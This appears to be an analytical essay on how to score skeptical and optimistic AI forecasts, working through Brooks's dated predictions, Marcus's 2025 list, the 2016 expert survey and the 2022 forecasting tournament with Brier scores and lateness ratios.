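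One objection to counting open claims is that a skeptic can improve his record by making more "never" claims, since these can stay open forever. If a skeptic with ten claims, four of them refuted, adds ten more about machines never truly loving anyone, his failure rate drops from 40% to 20%, and no test of the new claims can raise it again. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an earlier version of Armstrong and colleagues' discussion of Dreyfus, thought that a good hypothesis should be falsifiable both ways. That rule would exclude every "never" claim.

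The rule is too strict because it would exclude Bar-Hillel, who named a specific sentence that a single program could have used to refute him at any time after 1960. He risked being proven wrong, so he deserves some credit for a claim that survived half a century.

The objection is much weaker if the judge excludes claims that no observation could disprove, counting them as neither successes nor failures for the skeptic. This removes the ten claims about love. If two of the ten original claims are like Searle's, it removes those too, and four of the remaining eight have been disproved, or 50%.

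The comparison should also exclude trivial claims. Papert remarked that a computer can't draw a round square, and neither can a person. A skeptic who predicted this would always be right without having shown any judgment. One workable test is whether some informed person at the time expected the opposite. Dreyfus's claim about chess passes easily, because Simon and Newell had publicly forecast a computer champion by 1967.

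### Changing the terms after a success

When a machine does what a skeptic said it couldn't, the skeptic often replies that the task didn't need intelligence after all. This reply infuriates optimists, but it can be a reasonable conclusion. Hofstadter believed that excellent chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Concluding instead that Deep Blue was generally intelligent would have been absurd, because it could only play chess.

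His revision was fair because he admitted that his earlier belief was wrong. His forecast still counts as a failure, and his new opinion about chess and thought is a separate claim. A skeptic who offered chess as the test and later says it never mattered is trying to erase a failed forecast.

Optimists change the terms too, usually by lowering the standard for success. Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem. Reviewing a collection of AI papers, the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby praised a program for finding a new proof about isosceles triangles that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, around the year 300, and the theorem is one that schoolchildren learn. Dreyfus also mocked two researchers for defining progress as any movement towards the ultimate goal, saying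 that by that definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

When a skeptic revises a claim, the revision is easiest to trust if it comes before the next test. Gary Marcus said that newer language models had fixed some of his examples from 2020 but none of the general problems behind them. Arguing about the old examples won't settle whether he is right or making an excuse. He could write new examples that capture the general problems and agree on a pass mark with someone who expects the next model to succeed. If the model passes, he would have to give up the general claim too.

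## Scoring "not before" and "centuries away"

Many skeptics predict that a machine won't do something before a certain year, or that human-level AI is centuries away, rather than that these things will never happen. Such predictions can come true, but everyone involved may die before they can be confirmed.

We can start scoring sooner by turning the phrase into a probability for each year. Each year that passes is then evidence about which forecaster was closer, even if nothing happens.

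### From a phrase to a curve

The simplest curve gives the event the same chance of happening every year until it happens. The whole curve then follows from its median alone, the number of years after which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.

Chance that the event hasn't happened after t years = 0.5^(t ÷ median)

Suppose an optimist has a median of 15 years, and a skeptic says "centuries", which we read as a median of 200 years. The yearly rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median, which is about 4.6% for the optimist and 0.35% for the skeptic. The last column of the table uses another reading of "centuries", with no chance for the first hundred years and then a steady chance that puts the median at 200.

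| Years without the event | Optimist, median 15 | Skeptic, steady chance, median 200 | Skeptic, no chance for 100 years, median 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 30 | 25% | 90% | 100% |
| 70 | 4% | 78% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 50% | 50% |

If nothing has arrived after 30 years, the optimist had given that outcome a 25% chance and the steady skeptic 90%, so someone who found the two forecasts equally believable at the start should now find the skeptic's 3.6 times as believable. After 70 years the chances are 4% and 78%, which makes the skeptic's forecast about 20 times as believable.

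To score an arrival, we multiply the chance a forecaster gave that the event would not have happened yet by the chance they gave of its happening that year if it hadn't already. If it arrives at the thirty-year mark, the optimist's figure is 25% × 4.6%, or 1.15%, and the skeptic's is 90% × 0.35%, or 0.31%. That favours the optimist by about 3.7 to 1, although the event took twice as long as the optimist's median forecast. An arrival favours the optimist until about year 61, and the skeptic after that.

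The Brier score can also handle this case, but only if someone picks a checkpoint. In this example, the optimist gave a 75% chance of arrival within thirty years, and the skeptic gave 10%. If the event hasn't happened by the thirty-year checkpoint, the optimist scores 0.56 and the skeptic scores 0.01. If it happened a month before the checkpoint, the scores are 0.06 and 0.81. A month's difference shouldn't matter that much. Comparing whole curves avoids this problem and lets open and settled forecasts go into the same calculation. For several independent events, the scorer multiplies the odds together.

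### What "centuries" leaves open

The two skeptics in the table have the same median, and either could say "centuries" in conversation. After 70 years without the event, the skeptic who allowed no early chance is favored over the optimist by 25 to 1, slightly better than the steady skeptic's 20 to 1. But if the event arrives in year 30, the steady skeptic loses to the optimist by 3.7 to 1, while the other, who had called that impossible, loses by an infinite margin that no later success can offset.

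A scorer who doesn't state the curve can therefore make the same skeptic look mildly unlucky or completely refuted. To be fair, the scorer should look for what the forecaster said about the near term and, if there is nothing, report the result under both readings.

The steady curve can also be too lenient, especially for forecasters who said how sure they were. In 1970 I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. A steady yearly chance with a median of 24 years implies a 20% chance of no such machine by 2026, which would not make his forecast a bad miss. But if we read "give or take ten years" as one standard deviation on a bell curve, 2026 is 3.2 standard deviations late, and his forecast implied a chance of only about one in 1,500 that the machine would take that long.

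Quiet years always favour the most extreme skeptic. After 70 of them, a forecaster who said "never" leads the steady skeptic by 1.27 to 1, because "never" gave the quiet years a 100% chance. This is a poor reason to say "never", since the lead stays small for generations and a single arrival would eliminate it.

### Two skeptics who named a time

In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other AI researchers, including Seymour Papert, later joined McCarthy's side. In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the day. He lost a game but won the match and the bet. In 1989 he lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought.

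Levy's claim was a "not before" forecast, and it was right with eleven years to spare. His opponents were too early, since the ten years they allowed became 21, a lateness ratio of at least 2.1. The bet is weaker evidence of what Levy expected after 1978, because accepting even money shows only that he thought his chance of losing within ten years was below half. That is consistent with expecting to lose in 1980 or in 2080.

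In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who was fond of the board game Go, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, or even longer. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

Hut's forecast was bad, but it wasn't the flat failure people usually describe, because he said "may". If we read him as giving a median of 100 years with a steady chance each year, he gave a 12% probability of arrival within 19 years. A rival who had said twenty years in 1997, read the same way, would have given about three times as much probability to arrival when it happened. On the harsher reading, that it could not happen for a century, Hut gave the actual outcome zero probability and loses to the rival by an infinite margin.

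Hut's lateness ratio is 0.19, so the event came in less than a fifth of the time he expected. The chess milestone took four times as long as Simon and Newell forecast. Hut's error is larger in years (81 against 30), but only because he forecast a longer wait.

### Brooks's list of 2018

Levy and Hut each left one scorable forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks left dozens. When Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, published them on New Year's Day, he remarked that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. His list covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He uses three labels:

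- **NET** ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before the stated year.
- **BY** means that it will have happened by the end of the stated year.
- **NIML** ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

He promised to review the list every January until then. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) said he would mark accurate forecasts green, overly pessimistic ones red and overly optimistic ones blue. Under this comparison's rules, red marks a skeptic's error and blue marks an optimist's.

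Brooks keeps a much better record of his predictions than most forecasters do. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded the past forecasts of well-known futurists and found that poor predictors often picked out a few that had come true and used them to sell the next batch. Brooks reprints his whole list. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) also argued that optimists couldn't blame the first year of Covid for their misses, because failing to allow for the unexpected was exactly their mistake.

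Rodney Brooks's score counts only the predictions he put on his list. He nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he decided that he knew nothing about pricing it. The score also doesn't count developments he failed to predict. He admits that he didn't foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, and that he had no idea language models would be the next big thing in AI. His 2018 list covered robot hands in some detail but didn't mention machines that write computer programs.

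### Floors and estimates

The 2026 version of the list contains 53 dates, counting each one separately: 36 "no earlier than" dates, six "not in my lifetime", ten "by" dates and one with no label. So about four fifths are predictions that something won't happen before a certain time, and all of those come out right if nothing happens.

A "no earlier than" date can be a floor, meaning the forecaster is confident the event won't happen sooner, or an estimate of when it will happen. Brooks defines it as a floor but often discusses it as an estimate. For example, he said in 2018 that a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, would not appear in a laboratory demonstration before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030, or as an affordable one before 2035. Brooks (2026) warned in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the two product dates were "in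 real danger" because nobody had even demonstrated the ability. A continued lack of robots could show that an estimate was too early, but it couldn't prove a floor wrong.

Brooks's record looks good on one reading and bad on the other. Of his 36 "no earlier than" dates, 23 have passed or been closed early by Brooks. By his own account, he clearly got one of these wrong by being too pessimistic. He had predicted that venture capitalists wouldn't realise before 2021 that a start-up needed more than "X + Deep Learning", and he later admitted he wrote this out of frustration.

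If his dates were floors, each with a 10% chance that the event would happen sooner, two or three events should have happened before their dates. Only one did, which is well within ordinary luck. If the dates were medians, eleven or twelve events should have happened before their dates. In that case his dates were much too early, and he was too optimistic despite being a famous skeptic.

Brooks (2026) agrees with the second description. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concluded that the list had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic, which he found ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

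A forecaster who said nothing on the list would ever happen would also have been proved wrong very rarely, so a "not before" date that holds up shows skill only if well-informed people expected the event sooner. They did expect self-driving cars sooner. Brooks keeps a snapshot of a web page from March 2017 that collected predictions by major executives. Eighteen of the twenty he still tracks had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by his definition of self-driving. Because he didn't choose these forecasts one by one, they are a fairer comparison than a collection of famous failures.

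His forecast that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027 is the easiest to check because it includes a number. People on Twitter called him a pessimist, and in early 2024 he wrote that the forecast had looked pessimistic a year before. Sales then stalled, and the share reached only 10.5% in its best quarter of 2025, when buyers rushed to use an expiring tax credit. Anyone grading the forecast in early 2023 might well have expected it to fail.

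### Things delivered in another form

In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where something has already happened that looks like what he said would take much longer, but differs from what people had promised.

His main example is Waymo, Google's robotaxi company. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would take passengers between arbitrary places before 2032. By January 2025 he was writing that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". If that service counts, it is his worst miss, and it arrived in less than half of the fourteen years he had set as a minimum.

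Brooks objects that the cars depend on people. Customer agents take calls from passengers, and remote staff can instruct a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off thousands of traffic lights. At many of them, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

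Part of Brooks's defence is sound, because he stated the condition before he needed it. In his 2019 scorecard, he wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) gave the same reason for not counting Waymo's early service in Chandler, Arizona, and added that the taxis didn't run in the rain and that Chandler, the 84th largest US city, wasn't a major one.

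The weaker part is treating "advising" a car as "operating" it. Waymo's remote staff choose between options or point the car in the right direction, while the car steers and brakes. Brooks can reasonably say that a firm paying these people hasn't removed the cost of the driver, which was much of the reason for building the cars. But his 2018 forecast was about a taxi service, not its profits. A San Francisco taxi driver who planned a career around 2032 would say the forecast failed, and a scorer who reads it as its first readers would have should say the same.

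Brooks's strictness doesn't always help him. His list said that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use in 2025. He marked this as too optimistic because chatbots still lack a proper memory of past events. A more lenient judge might mark it correct because ChatGPT can refer to earlier conversations. He also relaxed his definition of driverless taxis to include services like Waymo's, and he still expects to be right that they won't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028.

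He seems to apply his definitions fairly consistently, but he is the only judge. He also runs a company that makes warehouse robots, and he compared Waymo unfavourably with it in the same passage.

Flying cars are his other example. In 2018 he used the term for vehicles that could both drive on roads and fly, and he said that ordinary buyers wouldn't be able to get one before 2036. Companies now use it for small electric helicopters without wheels. Brooks reported in July 2026 that none of these was in commercial service either, so the forecast has held so far under both definitions.

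### The "by" forecasts and the end of deep learning

The ten "by" dates test Brooks harder, because they come out wrong if nothing happens. Two, for 2031 and 2040, are still open.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | 2017 | Already true when he published the list | Not a forecast |
| The technical press reports those limits | 2018 | Several such articles appeared | Right |
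| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | 2020 | *The Economist* reported disappointment with AI | Wrong |
| People agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2027 | Language models, which are deep learning | Open |
| A private company flies people on a suborbital flight | 2018 | Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018 | Right |
| A US rocket carries people into orbit again | 2021 | SpaceX did this in May 2020 | Right |
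| A second US company does the same | 2022 | Boeing did this in June 2024 | Wrong |
| Paying customers make suborbital flights more than once a week | 2026 | Both companies in the business paused their flights | Wrong |

By Brooks's own standards, he got the first six forecasts right and the last two wrong, a score of 75%. On the strict reading, only six forecasts count, and he got three of them right, or 50%. The two scores differ only because of the forecasts about deep learning.

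He had predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start saying the era of deep learning was over. In early 2020 he thought reporters were "not quite at the tipping point". A year later he declared the forecast met, while admitting that hype was still the main theme of press coverage. His best evidence was an article in *The Economist* about a growing awareness of AI's limitations. But reporting that a technology has disappointed people is different from reporting that its era is over, and deep learning's era was not over.

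Brooks forecast that the "next big thing" would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he says it came in 2023 with ChatGPT and similar systems, though he calls himself lucky on the date. But he had specified something beyond deep learning, and he also writes that language models are built from deep networks with many more layers. The start date holds up, since there was no agreed successor to deep learning by 2023. The end date remains open until the end of 2027.

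His accompanying comments make this forecast hard to get wrong. He wrote in 2018 that the next big thing would be something people were already working on and had published papers about. When a reader asked which papers, he replied that thousands appeared every year and nobody could know which line of work would succeed. Almost any successful technique would fit that description. His timing estimate is more specific, because it ruled out 2018 to 2022.

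In his January 2021 scorecard, Brooks made a forecast that isn't in his tables. He compared GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, to a Ouija board, on which people see what they wish to see, and thought its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. Later that year GitHub began offering Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. Brooks now describes coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field, but his score has never reflected the GPT-3 forecast because he scores only the tables.

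*Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes a warning from Brooks, also outside the tables, that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". The warning is hedged and has no date, so it cannot be marked wrong. Two years later he wrote that AI and robotics were at the peak of popular hype, the craziest he had seen in fifty years. The Los Angeles Times column also said that events had finally vindicated the robotaxi skeptics, because the authorities had ordered cars off the streets. By the end of 2025, Waymo was operating in five US cities.

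In one of his scorecards after 2021, Brooks counted 14 of his forecasts as right, one as too pessimistic and one as too optimistic. Most of the 14 would still count as right under a hostile reading. The doubtful marks are concentrated in his forecasts about AI research, where his wording was loosest and his opinions were strongest. Those forecasts are more relevant to his views on language models than his record on driverless cars, which some people cite as a reason to trust those views.

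### Calling forecasts early

In July 2026 Brooks marked seven forecasts before their dates had arrived and announced that he would stop printing the tables. Nineteen forecasts remain open, including five he labeled "not in my lifetime".

Six of the seven early calls were "no earlier than" dates that he marked as correct. They covered the fifty taxi cities, city-centre bans on human drivers, electric car sales, regular paid flights into orbit, robots that help the elderly with several physical tasks, and robots that carry packages from the van into the house. The seventh was the "by 2026" date for frequent suborbital flights, which became impossible to meet when Blue Origin paused its programme for two years. He introduced both early spaceflight calls by saying that events guaranteed his predictions were correct, but a few paragraphs later he explained that he had been too optimistic about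 suborbital flights.

The forecasts look safe. Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026, and it would have to expand to five times that number in one year to prove the taxi forecast wrong. For the two kinds of robot, Brooks argues that the remaining eighteen months won't be enough after more than eight years without visible progress.

That argument is an extrapolation, and his own list contains a counterexample. In January 2021 he saw no real candidate for the next big thing in AI, but by his own account it had arrived two years later. A "no earlier than" forecast can fail on any day before its date, so marking it correct early means making a new forecast with 100% confidence. It would be better to mark these six as provisionally right, perhaps at 97%, and settle each one when its date arrives.

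Losing the tables will also make his forecasts harder for outsiders to check, because the tables put each one next to its original date and his later comments. Even the tables were not quite reliable. His scorecards for 2019, 2020 and 2021 give 2022 as the earliest year for a first, restricted driverless taxi service, while both of his 2026 posts give 2021. He says he has never changed the original text, so this is probably a copying error, and it seems to make no difference to the verdict. But a similar unnoticed error in another date could matter more.

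Brooks will keep writing annual reviews, which will now also cover five new predictions for the decade to 2036. These are vaguer than his 2018 predictions. One says that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", which will be hard to score because "pathetic" is a matter of judgment. Another expects small but "impactful" academic work on new kinds of neural computation. The 2018 list had faults, but it included measurable quantities such as a percentage of car sales and a number of cities.

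### Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen

Gary Marcus's forecasts had a much shorter deadline. At the start of 2025 he published 25 predictions for the year, which he sorted by confidence in *Review of past predictions*: 17 high, six medium and two low. At the end of the year, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, or 94%.

He gave no probabilities, but if "high confidence" means 90%, he should have expected to get about 15 right. So he was well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.06.

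The questions were easy. Nine of the 17 predictions were that something would "continue", such as unreliable models, hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model produces), reasoning mistakes, copyright lawsuits or weak regulation. Most of the others were that something dramatic wouldn't happen within twelve months. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI and always answered "no change" would have got nearly all of them right.

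A crowd of forecasters makes a better baseline, and one exists for some of his predictions. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* turned several of them into questions on a public forecasting site. In November 2025 the crowd gave artificial general intelligence a 4% chance of arriving that year, and it was 99.9% sure that AI would replace less than a tenth of the world's workforce. Marcus was right about both, but he gained almost nothing over this baseline. If he meant 90%, the crowd beat him on the question about general intelligence, with a Brier score of 0.0016 against his 0.01. The comparison is a little unfair, because the crowd's odds come from the end of the year, when the answers were clearer. A proper baseline would use the odds from the day he published.

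"No AGI in 2025" wasn't an entirely trivial prediction, because Elon Musk had publicly predicted otherwise, and Marcus deserves credit for disagreeing with him in writing. But beating the boldest forecaster available is weak evidence of how Marcus would do against a sensible one.

A commenter on Marcus's blog showed how little some of the predictions ruled out by rewriting them as an AI enthusiast might, without changing which outcomes they fit. "No AGI this year" became "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!" The prediction that no system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks became an announcement that one system might solve up to four.

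The wording also gives the scorer a lot of room. Only two of the 17 predictions, those about the four tasks and the tenth of the workforce, contain a number that would settle them. The others depend on words such as "modest", "few" and "haunt". One of the 17 combines three earlier predictions. Marcus also didn't say which prediction had failed when he reported the total, so anyone checking his count has to score the whole list again and can't tell whether he missed an easy prediction or a hard one.

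His less confident predictions would be more informative, but the headline figure leaves them out. With medium confidence, he predicted that valuations of big AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but they rose. With low confidence, he said that we may well see a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. The Metaculus crowd put the chance of that at 19%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored Chinese group had used its model Claude to carry out most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations. If a judge accepts that as large-scale and reads "may well" as 40%, Marcus scores 0.36 and the crowd scores 0.66. This one guess would then count for more in his favour than all the predictions about hallucinations.

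He also reported on earlier years, writing that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round, and it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion. He asked for partial credit for calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment.

He was more generous to himself about the seven predictions he considered his core set for 2024. He judged all seven essentially correct, with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. One prediction was that there would be no massive advance that year. He measured this against GPT-5, which hadn't appeared, so by his standard he was right. People who regard the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the biggest advance in years would mark it wrong. Both judgments are honest, which is why forecasters shouldn't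 score their own predictions.

The choice of judge can affect the score considerably. Ray Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 about twice as high as volunteers did. Nobody has published a comparable regrading of Brooks's whole list or of Marcus's 17, so their self-scores should carry less weight than an independent count would.

A check can be simple. Before the year begins, the forecaster can write down the opposite of each prediction and ask someone who disagrees with him whether they would bet on it. If nobody would, the prediction can stay on the list but shouldn't count towards the score. Anyone who does take the other side can then help judge the result.

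Marcus already has one forecast of this kind, a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on how many tasks from a list of difficult ones AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. In November 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave Marcus an 85.5% chance of winning. He has also predicted that people will remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, though valuations "may go up before they fall". That prediction has no deadline, so no rise in valuations could prove it wrong, however long it lasted.

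## Testing whether the errors were systematic or depended on the task

Rodney Brooks was right to doubt that driverless taxis would spread quickly, and wrong to think that GPT-3's rants would keep it out of serious products. Someone who wants to correct for his errors needs to know whether to shift all his forecasts in the same direction or move some earlier and others later. The same question applies to groups of forecasters.

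### The common-factor test

The lateness ratio makes it possible to tell these cases apart. Write the ratio for each task as a product:

lateness ratio for task i = k × eᵢ

Here k is a factor shared by all tasks, and eᵢ is the remaining factor specific to task i. The geometric mean of the ratios estimates k. If dividing each ratio by k leaves numbers close to 1, the error was systematic, and multiplying every forecast wait by k would have fixed it. If the remaining numbers are far apart, the error depended on the task.

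Suppose a forecaster expects three tasks to take ten years each, and they take 18, 20 and 22. The ratios of actual to forecast time are 1.8, 2 and 2.2, so their geometric mean, k, is about 2. If she had doubled her forecasts to 20 years, she would have missed by at most two years. A second forecaster also predicts ten years for each of three tasks, which take 4, 10 and 25. His ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so k is exactly 1. Doubling his forecasts would make the one for the slowest task more accurate and the other two less accurate.

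Open tasks have no final ratio yet, so if a list includes them, a scorer can stretch or shrink all the forecast dates by a trial factor and see whether the Brier score improves. A factor chosen to fit the results tends to look a little better than it is, so it is safer to choose it on half of the tasks and test it on the other half.

### The 2016 survey

The best data for this test come from a May and June 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 352 responded. They asked about human-level AI and 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Each researcher saw four of the tasks, and at least 24 people judged each one.

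*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some researchers named the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Patrick Levermore, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the answers from researchers who had named years. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. He then tried moving every forecast later or sooner by the same factor, and each change made the score worse.

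The figures in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) differ between versions because two verdicts changed within days of publication.

| Forecasts | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| All 1.5 times later | 0.26 in the summary, 0.27 in the main text | 0.26 in the summary, 0.27 in the main text |
| All 1.5 times sooner | 0.27 in the summary, 0.26 in the main text | 0.29 |

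The average squared error rose from 0.19 to 0.21 because of a single task, explaining a computer's moves in a game. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* persuaded Levermore to reverse his verdicts on that task and on StarCraft. He changed StarCraft to unmet because DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best, and he changed explaining moves to met because ChatGPT could do it in chess and Scrabble. Levermore had rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. StarCraft was at 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met, so its new verdict made no difference. Explaining moves was at 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

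The two figures for "later", 0.26 and 0.27, probably differ because of an editing slip. If a task that hasn't reached its 10% date counts as 0%, multiplying the dates in his table by 1.5 gives 0.262 with the first set of verdicts and 0.268 with the revised set. The revised score is therefore 0.27, and the 0.26 in the summary is probably left over from the first set. The same method gives only about 0.25 for "sooner", so his 0.29 may overstate the penalty for greater optimism.

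A score of 0.21 is also close to the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. Someone who knew only that about ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that total in 2016, so the researchers deserve some credit for guessing it. But the score is little evidence that they could tell which tasks would be achieved.

To test this, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31. He shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance of happening by the end of 2021, and four of them happened, compared with six of the other 24. Luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the forecasts about one time in five.

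The result also depends on the disputed verdict for the high-school history essay. Levermore marked it as unmet because he couldn't find a fully machine-written essay that had earned high marks. If it counts as met, the researchers score 0.24, and by his figures both the later and sooner versions score 0.29.

### Six early, six late

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* by when each task was first achieved. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, which suggests no bias in either direction.

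His dates also allow the common-factor test on lateness ratios. The researchers' median forecast was ten years for each of six tasks that took five or six, a ratio of 0.5 or 0.6. These were filming a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining game moves. Poker took three years, as forecast. Beating the best human players of the mobile game Angry Birds was forecast to take four years and still hadn't happened after seven, so its ratio was at least 1.75.

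No single factor corrects both groups of forecasts. Multiplying the predicted waiting times by 0.6 would correct the question-answering forecasts but move the Angry Birds forecast to 2018. Multiplying them by 1.75 would move the question-answering forecast to 2033.

Part of the problem is that the researchers hardly distinguished between tasks. The median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including assembling any Lego set, winning a five-kilometre race with a two-legged robot and answering open-ended questions. People who pick ten years for anything that sounds moderately hard will be early on some tasks and late on others even if their average is right.

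Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. Alexander found that AI had achieved nine tasks earlier than the new forecasts and none later, and that eight of the nine fell outside the surveyed researchers' 90% confidence range. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT completed five of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also did not expect a computer to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although one had reached that standard in 2019.

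In 2023, forecasts from the 2022 survey could be shown to be too late but not too early, because the soonest median date was 2024. The fact that nine were too late and none too early therefore doesn't establish a systematic error. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse than their predecessors on the tasks that had already happened, but a full comparison won't be possible until the rest of their forecast dates have passed.

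Alexander thinks both groups may have been giving a number of years that sounded reasonable, regardless of when they were asked. The median predicted date moved about three years later over the six years between surveys. If researchers always say "six years" for a task that sounds hard but possible, their forecast will look very accurate if the task is achieved six years later and badly wrong if it is achieved three months later.

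The researchers also moved some dates earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which other researchers repeated many of the questions. The date for AI to write a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060.

### The list in 2026

Alexander's grading seems to be the latest complete one. The researchers who gave probabilities were answering about 2026, so their ten-year forecasts have now come due. These probabilities add up to 12.9, which means they expected about 13 of the 32 tasks. (Averaging both kinds of answer, Grace and colleagues put 20 tasks at even odds or better within ten years, but a task at 51% still has nearly an even chance of not happening.)

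Strict and generous judges would grade some tasks differently, so a provisional grading for October 2026 has to allow for both. The strict column below counts 12 tasks as met: the ten that Levermore accepted, the school essay, and matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a famously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems.

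The generous column adds ten more: amateur-standard translation, reading aloud like a voice actor, recognising an object from one picture, phone banking, two kinds of pop song, publishable theorems, the five-kilometre race, playing an unfamiliar game like a beginner, and beating professional testers at every Atari game. These verdicts are uncertain. For example, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set in 2020, yet both Levermore and Alexander marked the Atari task unmet.

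| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected by 2026 | Met, strict judge | Met, generous judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, questions and code | 9 | 4.1 | 7 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Images, music, phone banking and others | 11 | 3.7 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 12 | 22 |

Under the strict verdicts, the researchers' forecast total is almost exactly right, but they underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in games and robotics. Under the generous verdicts, they were too skeptical overall, mostly about language, pictures and music. Their Brier score is about 0.25 with the strict verdicts and 0.33 with the generous ones, no better than giving a 50% probability every time.

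Forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked to name a year gave an AI-written top-forty song a 50% chance within ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. The gap was larger for human-level AI. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task, the median forecast was 40 years, but when it asked about automating every occupation, the median was 90 years. A correction factor calculated from one version of a question would therefore be wrong for the other.

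### The 2022 tournament

Researchers might be bad at forecasting simply because it isn't their job. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put specialists alongside superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on all sorts of questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, worked through four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

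By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the resolved questions concerned tests of AI. Three of the tests were MATH, which consists of competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU, which has exam questions across many subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

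| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

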